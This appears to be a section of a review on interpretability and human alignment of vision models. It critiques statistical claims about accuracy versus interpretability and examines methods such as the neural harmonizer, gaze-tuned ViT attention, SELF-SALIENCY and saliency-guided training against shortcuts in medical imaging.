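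The same score can give different results depending on how it measures similarity. *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that features from VideoMAE, a video model, scored 0.97 for consistency, compared with 0.32 to 0.37 for DINOv2, when the similarity of images was measured using each model's own representation. When it was measured using CLIP for both, they each scored about 0.68.

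The features may also reflect the SAE more than the model. In language models, Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs with some parts held at or near random values scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. Colin and colleagues checked their features by training a second SAE for each model. Between 50% and 84% of the features reappeared, and using only those features changed a model's clicking score by at most 3.3 points.

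The SAEs captured about 71% of the variation in the two supervised models' activity, but 90% for SigLIP. Across the six models, those whose SAEs captured more of the variation tended to have lower clicking scores (a correlation of about −0.76, calculated from the published figures). The SAEs may have missed some of the less interpretable activity in the supervised models, which would make those models seem easier to interpret than they are.

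### Why six models cannot show independence

Colin and colleagues conclude that interpretability is independent of performance because none of its correlations with performance was significant. With six models, a correlation must be larger than about 0.81 in either direction to be significant. An approximate 95% confidence interval for a correlation $r$ across $n$ models is

$$\tanh\left(\operatorname{artanh}(r) \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right)$$

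This gives a range from −0.93 to 0.54 for the correlation of −0.48 between ImageNet accuracy and clicking. The data are compatible with both no relation and a very strong trade-off. All six estimates for classification and segmentation are negative, and the one for classification is close to the correlation that Zimmermann and colleagues found across 835 models. Only the grouping test gave correlations near zero.

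The larger study scored individual units, so it can't show whether SAE features are harder to interpret in more capable models. More accurate models may pack more features into each unit, which would make the units harder to understand even if the features were just as clear. Many of the 835 models are also close variants of one another, so they provide less evidence than 835 unrelated models would.

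The positive findings of the 2026 study are uncertain for the same reason. The correlation of 0.91 between locality and clicking has an interval of 0.38 to 0.99. The study also calculated more than 30 correlations between interpretability and other properties without correcting for the number of tests. After a strict correction, only the correlation of 0.99 between locality and plausibility would remain significant. The researchers acknowledge that six models give little statistical power and make it hard to separate properties that occur together. Accuracy is one of these properties, since the foundation models were both more accurate on ImageNet and less interpretable than ViT-B.

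A study would need about 29 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of −0.5, and about 85 to detect one of −0.3. To support the claim that accuracy and interpretability are independent, the confidence interval must exclude every correlation large enough to matter, so a non-significant result is not enough. If the estimated correlation were exactly zero, about 97 models would narrow the interval to between −0.2 and 0.2. Colin and colleagues paid each participant $2.95, so repeating their study at the same scale per model would cost roughly $21,000 in participant payments for 97 models. The sample should include accurate and inaccurate models from each training method so that researchers can separate the effect of accuracy from that of the method.

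Even that study couldn't show whether a trade-off is necessary, because Rudin's claim also covers models that could be built but haven't been. A more direct test would be to train pairs of models that differ only in whether the training objective rewards local features, then compare their accuracy and interpretability. DINOv3, whose training promotes local features, gives some reason for optimism because it was among the most capable of the six models and scored 8.6 points higher than DINOv2 on clicking. But the two models also differ in other ways, such as patch size, so we can't attribute the gain to locality alone.

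## Can a model be trained to use the evidence people use?

Training can bring a model's importance maps much closer to people's, often without reducing its accuracy. Few researchers have directly tested whether the model's answers then also depend on the evidence people use. The most convincing results come from the neural harmonizer method, because models trained with it also behaved more like people in a test that didn't require a map of the model.

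### The neural harmonizer

Fel and colleagues designed the neural harmonizer to remove the trade-off they had found between accuracy and human alignment. It adds the mismatch between a model's gradient map and people's ClickMe map to the ordinary training objective. For each training image that has a click map, the procedure is:

1. Compute the model's gradient map.
2. Blur and shrink both maps repeatedly, which gives a stack of versions from fine to coarse (a Gaussian pyramid).
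3. At every level, rescale each map to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then set negative values to zero, so that only areas of above-average importance remain.
4. Measure the distance between the two maps at every level and add these distances to the classification loss.
5. Adjust the model's weights to reduce the total.

The complete loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_1 \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left\lVert z\big(P_i(g(f_\theta, x))\big)^+ - z\big(P_i(\phi)\big)^+ \right\rVert_2 + \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(f_\theta, x, y) + \lambda_2 \sum_j \theta_j^2$$

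Here $x$ is the image, $y$ is its correct label, and $f_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$. The gradient map is $g(f_\theta, x)$ and the click map is $\phi$. $P_i$ produces level $i$ of the $N$-level pyramid, $z$ is the rescaling function, and the raised plus sign sets negative values to zero. The double bars mean the square root of the summed squared differences. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the classification loss, which is small when the model gives the correct label a high probability. The last term discourages large weights, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how much the map term and the weight term count.

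Suppose a picture has four regions: a horse's head, its body, grass and sky. The click map gives them 8, 4, 0 and 0, and the gradient map gives them 2, 2, 8 and 0. After step 3, the click map is (1.51, 0.30, 0, 0) and the gradient map is (0, 0, 1.67, 0), so the distance between them is 2.27. A gradient map of (16, 8, 0, 0) would have a distance of zero from the click map, because rescaling removes differences in the overall size of the values. Fel, Felipe and colleagues explain in *Aligning human and machine vision*, the supplement to the study, that clicks are too imprecise to compare pixel by pixel. At the coarser levels, a model only has to match the general area.

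The researchers trained four models on ImageNet this way. A ViT's human alignment rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, and its accuracy improved by 4%. Two CNNs, VGG16 and ResNet50, improved similarly, while a third, EfficientNetB0, became much more aligned but hardly more accurate.

The higher accuracy doesn't prove that human evidence is better. *Visual Grounding Methods for VQA are Working for the Wrong Reasons!* (2020) examined methods that train models to base their answers on the relevant parts of an image. These methods improved performance through regularisation, where the extra training term reduced overfitting, rather than through better use of the image. A simple penalty that needed no human annotations worked about as well. Training a harmonized model on clicks for the wrong pictures would help to rule out this explanation, but Fel and colleagues report no such control.

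The higher alignment is also less informative than it looks, because the training optimised almost the same quantity. The toy model, for example, relied on grass even though its gradient map marked only the cow. That map already matches people's clicks, so the harmonizer's map penalty would be zero and would not reduce the model's reliance on grass.

The timed task, in which people and models judged whether partly revealed pictures showed an animal, provides better evidence. The harmonized ViT's accuracy varied with the amount of visible evidence in a more human-like way than the ordinary ViT's, although the training had not required this. This suggests that the training really changed how the model used the image. But the ViT's attention maps did not become more human-like. Attention rollout correlated with the click maps at 0.393 for the ordinary ViT and 0.38 for the harmonized one.

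### Robustness and brain activity

An adversarial attack changes an image's pixels slightly until the model's answer changes. In *Adversarial Alignment*, Linsley, Feng and colleagues (2023) searched for the smallest successful attack on each of 1,000 images. A harmonized ResNet50 was easier to fool than one with adversarial training (the average attack size was 14.69, compared with 23.95), but it was 14% more accurate on ImageNet.

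Successful attacks on harmonized models also matched people's clicks better than attacks on any other model. For example, they distorted a monkey's face and left the rest of the picture unchanged. A person is more likely to notice such a change than a faint pattern in the background. The training itself produces some of this match, because the attacks follow the model's gradient and the harmonizer trains the gradient to resemble the clicks.

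Harmonized models also predicted brain activity better. Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, used recordings from the inferotemporal cortex of two monkeys. Each monkey saw 14 pictures in many positions, so the researchers could map how strongly each part of a picture activated the neurons. Six harmonized models predicted the responses significantly better than the best of 135 other models in all three sets of recordings. This score doesn't use gradient maps, so it is more independent of the training objective. But 28 pictures is a small sample, and the neurons came from areas chosen for their response to faces. People often click on faces in ClickMe, so the advantage might be smaller for other neurons.

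*Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* (2023) reports that, on two other datasets of human judgments, harmonized models were on average only slightly more human-like than the baseline models.

### Tuning a vision transformer on gaze

The harmonizer changes a model's gradient map. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (Knights, 2026) trained the attention map instead. Knights started with Google's ViT-B/16 and used SALICON, which has human viewing data for 10,000 training and 5,000 validation photographs. SALICON uses mouse activity to approximate gaze.

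Knights adjusted only the attention layers, about a third of the model's parameters, and kept everything else fixed. His loss has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{MSE}(h, h_0) + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$ measures the mismatch between the model's attention rollout map and the human map. $h$ is the final state of the class token in the tuned model, and $h_0$ is the same state in the original model. Minimizing the mean squared error (MSE) between them keeps $h$ close to $h_0$. Knights set $\lambda = 1$, which gives both parts equal weight.

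He also trained a control model on shuffled human maps, so each picture came with another picture's map. A model can learn from shuffled maps that people tend to look at the centre, but not where they look in a particular picture. The tuned model's maps matched human maps better than the original model's and the control's did on all five measures of similarity.

The changes were real but mostly small. The table compares how widely the maps spread, measured by their entropy, and how much more attention they gave to some objects than to others, relative to the objects' area:

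| | Original | Shuffled control | Tuned | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, in bits | 15.42 | 15.41 | 15.38 | 14.99 |
| Extra attention to people and animals | 0.021 | 0.025 | 0.029 | 0.077 |
| Extra attention to small objects | −0.007 | 0.000 | 0.009 | 0.030 |

A completely uniform map would have an entropy of 15.61 bits. In terms of area, the original model's attention covered the equivalent of 87% of the picture, the tuned model's 85% and people's 65%. Tuning closed only about a tenth of the entropy gap between the model and people.

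The preference for large objects became a preference for small ones. Knights argues that simply copying the human maps can't easily explain this reversal. But the human maps already contain the preference for small objects, so a model that copied them well enough would acquire it too.

Accuracy did not change noticeably on ImageNet, distorted ImageNet pictures or ObjectNet. According to the Bayes factors Knights calculated, the ImageNet results were 222 times as likely if accuracy was equal as if it differed. The ratio was 243 for the distorted pictures and 89 for ObjectNet.

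The same approach failed on a ResNet-50. This CNN has no attention weights, so Knights used Grad-CAM maps and adjusted the last block of convolutional layers. The correlation with human maps fell from 0.39 to 0.11, and ImageNet accuracy fell from 80.3% to 68.7%. Knights suggests that a ViT's attention can be adjusted separately from its knowledge of objects, while a CNN's can't. That may be right, but the CNN became less human-like even though it was trained to become more so, so the optimisation itself may have gone wrong. Fel and colleagues used gradient maps and clicks to make a ResNet-50 both more accurate and more aligned with humans, so Knights's result doesn't show that CNNs can't learn from human maps.

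### What unchanged accuracy can mean

Knights concludes that making the ViT's attention more human-like did not reduce its accuracy. But accuracy would also stay the same if the attention map had never determined the answers, and his training procedure makes this possibility hard to dismiss. The final classifier uses only the class token's final state, and Knights kept the classifier fixed. The tuned model must therefore give the same answer as the original whenever it produces the same final state, however different its attention map. Half of the loss trains the model to reproduce the original's final state. This encouraged equal accuracy but did not guarantee it, because the benchmarks use different pictures from the tuning data.

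A model can change its attention map without changing its final state. The attention layers that Knights adjusted produce both the weights and the values. Suppose a patch has a weight of 0.2 and a value of 5, so it contributes 1 to the output. Tuning could double the weight to 0.4 and halve the value to 2.5, which would make the patch twice as bright on the map without changing its contribution.

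The ObjectNet result is weak evidence that tuning did little to change how the model uses the image. If the model had come to rely much less on backgrounds, its accuracy on objects in unusual settings might have improved.

An intervention would separate the two explanations. For each picture, a researcher could mark the region whose attention increased most through tuning and an equally large region whose attention decreased most. The next step is to replace each region with equally realistic content and record how far each model's score for the correct answer falls. With $E$ for the average fall, the change in reliance is

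$$D = \left(E^{\text{tuned}}_{\text{up}} - E^{\text{original}}_{\text{up}}\right) - \left(E^{\text{tuned}}_{\text{down}} - E^{\text{original}}_{\text{down}}\right)$$

Suppose the original model loses 10 points when the researcher replaces the region that gained attention and 20 when the researcher replaces the region that lost it. If the tuned model loses 18 and 12 points, $D$ is $8 - (-8) = 16$, and the model now relies more on the first region and less on the second. If it again loses 10 and 20, $D$ is 0, and tuning has changed the attention map but not the evidence behind the answers. Both outcomes are compatible with equal accuracy on complete pictures. Repeating the test on the shuffled control would show how much of any change comes from tuning in general. Knights reports no test of this kind.

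### Matching attention to the model's own words

A VLM that writes out its reasoning provides another possible target for its attention. Berger, Chechik and Dalal (2026), in *Look Where You Say You're Looking*, introduced SELF-SALIENCY, which rewards a model when its attention falls on the objects mentioned in its reasoning. A separate model finds these objects in the picture and draws boxes around them. For a reasoning step $s$, let $u$ be the set of patches inside the boxes and $a(p)$ the average attention from the words of the step to patch $p$. The score is

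$$q(s) = \frac{\frac{1}{|u|}\sum_{p \in u} a(p)}{\max_p a(p)}$$

For example, if the patches inside the boxes receive an average attention of 0.03 and the patch with the most attention receives 0.05, the score is 0.6. The researchers used the attention of two heads in layer 22 of Qwen3-VL-8B because high scores in these heads coincided most often with correct answers. The training also rewarded correct answers and the right format.

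Across 25 benchmarks, the trained model averaged 64.3 points, compared with 61.1 for the original. The same training without the attention reward reached 63.5, so about three quarters of the gain did not depend on that reward. A model trained with the *Saliency-R1* method, which rewards attention to boxes that people drew, averaged 63.6.

The score can rise because the model attends more to the regions it mentions, or because it mentions regions it already attends to. Berger and colleagues found mainly the second change. After training, the reasoning was about a third shorter, and its steps referred to larger regions. To measure attention separately from the text, they gave the same 200 reasoning texts to the versions of the model from before and after training. In the two rewarded heads, the mentioned regions received 46.2% of the visual attention both before and after training. Across all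 the heads of layer 22, their share rose slightly, from 61.2% to 62.1%.

The model's text therefore described more accurately where two of its heads attend. That could help a reader, but it doesn't show that the answer depends on the objects the text mentions. If the reasoning mentions a red cup, a researcher could change the cup's colour in the image and check whether both the reasoning and the answer change.

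### Protection against shortcuts

Training a model to use the evidence people use is appealing because people could then draw on their own knowledge to anticipate its errors. If a model recognises animals by their faces, a person can guess that it will do worse when the face is hidden. This benefit is plausible, but the studies of harmonized models did not test whether people predicted the models' mistakes better. There is more evidence on whether human guidance makes models rely less on shortcuts.

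In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (2019), Viviano, Simpson and colleagues planted shortcuts in two sets of chest X-rays. In one set, most training images of enlarged hearts came from one source, and this relation was reversed in the test images. In the other, they linked pneumonia in the same way to the direction from which the X-ray was taken. They also made versions without either link.

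They then trained networks to concentrate on a marked region, which was a circle that left out the image edges for the hearts and boxes around the signs of disease for pneumonia. One method shuffled all the pixels outside the region during training. ActDiff penalised differences between the network's internal states for the full image and for a copy with the outside pixels shuffled. GradMask penalised large gradients outside the region. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, where guessing gives 0.5:

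| | Hearts, shortcut | Hearts, no shortcut | Pneumonia, shortcut | Pneumonia, no shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| Outside pixels shuffled | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.75 |

All three methods helped when the training data contained a shortcut. Without a shortcut, shuffling and ActDiff made the networks perform worse, though ActDiff's result for the hearts varied greatly between training runs. The networks may have lost useful evidence outside the marked region, or the extra constraint may have made training harder.

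Models with better maps did not reliably give better answers. On the pneumonia task with the shortcut, ActDiff raised the score from 0.20 to 0.68, while the overlap between the gradient maps and the boxes fell from 0.10 to 0.08. GradMask raised the overlap to 0.17, but its score was no better than guessing. Viviano and colleagues point out that such methods can't remove a misleading cue inside the marked region.

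More recent studies of human guidance are also encouraging but not conclusive. *Divisive Decisions* (2025) compared ways of training with human maps. It used chest X-rays as a baseline and tested generalisation on the detection of fake iris images and artificial faces. Models could generalise better when the training also took account of the map for the wrong answer. For *GazeRIB* (2026), Kittisut, Gabriel and colleagues recorded the gaze of five radiologists and three trainees who repeatedly read the same 80 chest X-rays. They blacked out the areas that a reader had not viewed and trained seven networks on the masked images. The networks then graded the severity of lung disease in 2,897 other X-rays, which were unmasked.

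Training on the pooled gaze of three or more readers raised the F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, by 5.3 to 7.5 percentage points. A single reader's gaze did not significantly improve it, and the ViT got worse even with pooled gaze. Pooled gaze also helped on one collection of X-rays from elsewhere but made no significant difference on another. Some of the gain may come from additional training, because gaze training updated every layer, while only the final layers of the comparison networks were trained.

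The goal itself also has a problem, because the evidence people use depends on which people are studied. One reader's gaze preserved about 21% of an X-ray, while the combined gaze of all eight readers preserved 45%. Kittisut and colleagues acknowledge that masking discards diagnostic information, so a model trained on one expert's gaze may lose evidence that another expert would have used.

### Cues that people miss

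Some useful evidence is invisible to experts. REDMOD is a model that detects pancreatic cancer in CT scans before doctors can see a tumour. It identified 73% of cancers a median of about 16 months before diagnosis, according to Mayo Clinic's *AI identifies pancreatic cancer years before diagnosis, offering potential for earlier treatment*. Radiologists identified 39%, according to AuntMinnie's *AI algorithm beats radiologists at spotting early pancreatic cancer*. In scans from more than two years before diagnosis, REDMOD identified 68% of cancers and radiologists identified 23%.

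BMJ Group's *Offers potential to shift diagnosis to early stage, treatable disease, say researchers* states that REDMOD correctly classified just over 81% of cancer-free scans from 539 patients at several hospitals, so it wrongly flagged nearly one in five. The patients were not ethnically diverse, but testing at several hospitals makes it less likely that the model relies only on features specific to one scanner or one hospital's practices.

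In AGA's *AI model flags pancreatic cancer on CT more than a year before diagnosis*, one of the researchers, Dr. Goenka, says that the relevant information "exists below the threshold of human visual perception". Radiologists could not have marked these early signs for a model to learn from. Training a model to use the same region as a radiologist might do no harm, since both would examine the pancreas, but restricting it to properties that radiologists can see would remove its advantage. Linsley and colleagues, who argue for more human-like models in vision science, accept that strategies unlike ours may be highly valuable in analysing medical images.

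Cues that people miss can also be dangerous. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* describes networks that predict patients' pain from knee X-rays, which could help reduce unexplained racial disparities in pain. It also describes networks that recognise a patient's racial identity from chest X-rays, which nobody had known to be possible. If a disease were more common in one racial group in the training data, a diagnostic model could use racial identity as a shortcut. Limiting the model to the lungs would not prevent this if the lungs carried the information.

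Whether people use a cue is therefore an imperfect guide to whether it is valid. This guide works best when experts know why a cue should not count, as with the X-ray letters that differ between hospitals. Developers can then train a model to ignore the letters but still use the rest of the X-ray. When nobody knows whether an unfamiliar cue is valid, developers can train one model with human guidance and one without, and compare them on patients from hospitals that supplied no training images. If the unguided model is more accurate there too, the patients on whom the models disagree are good cases to search for evidence that the experts have missed.
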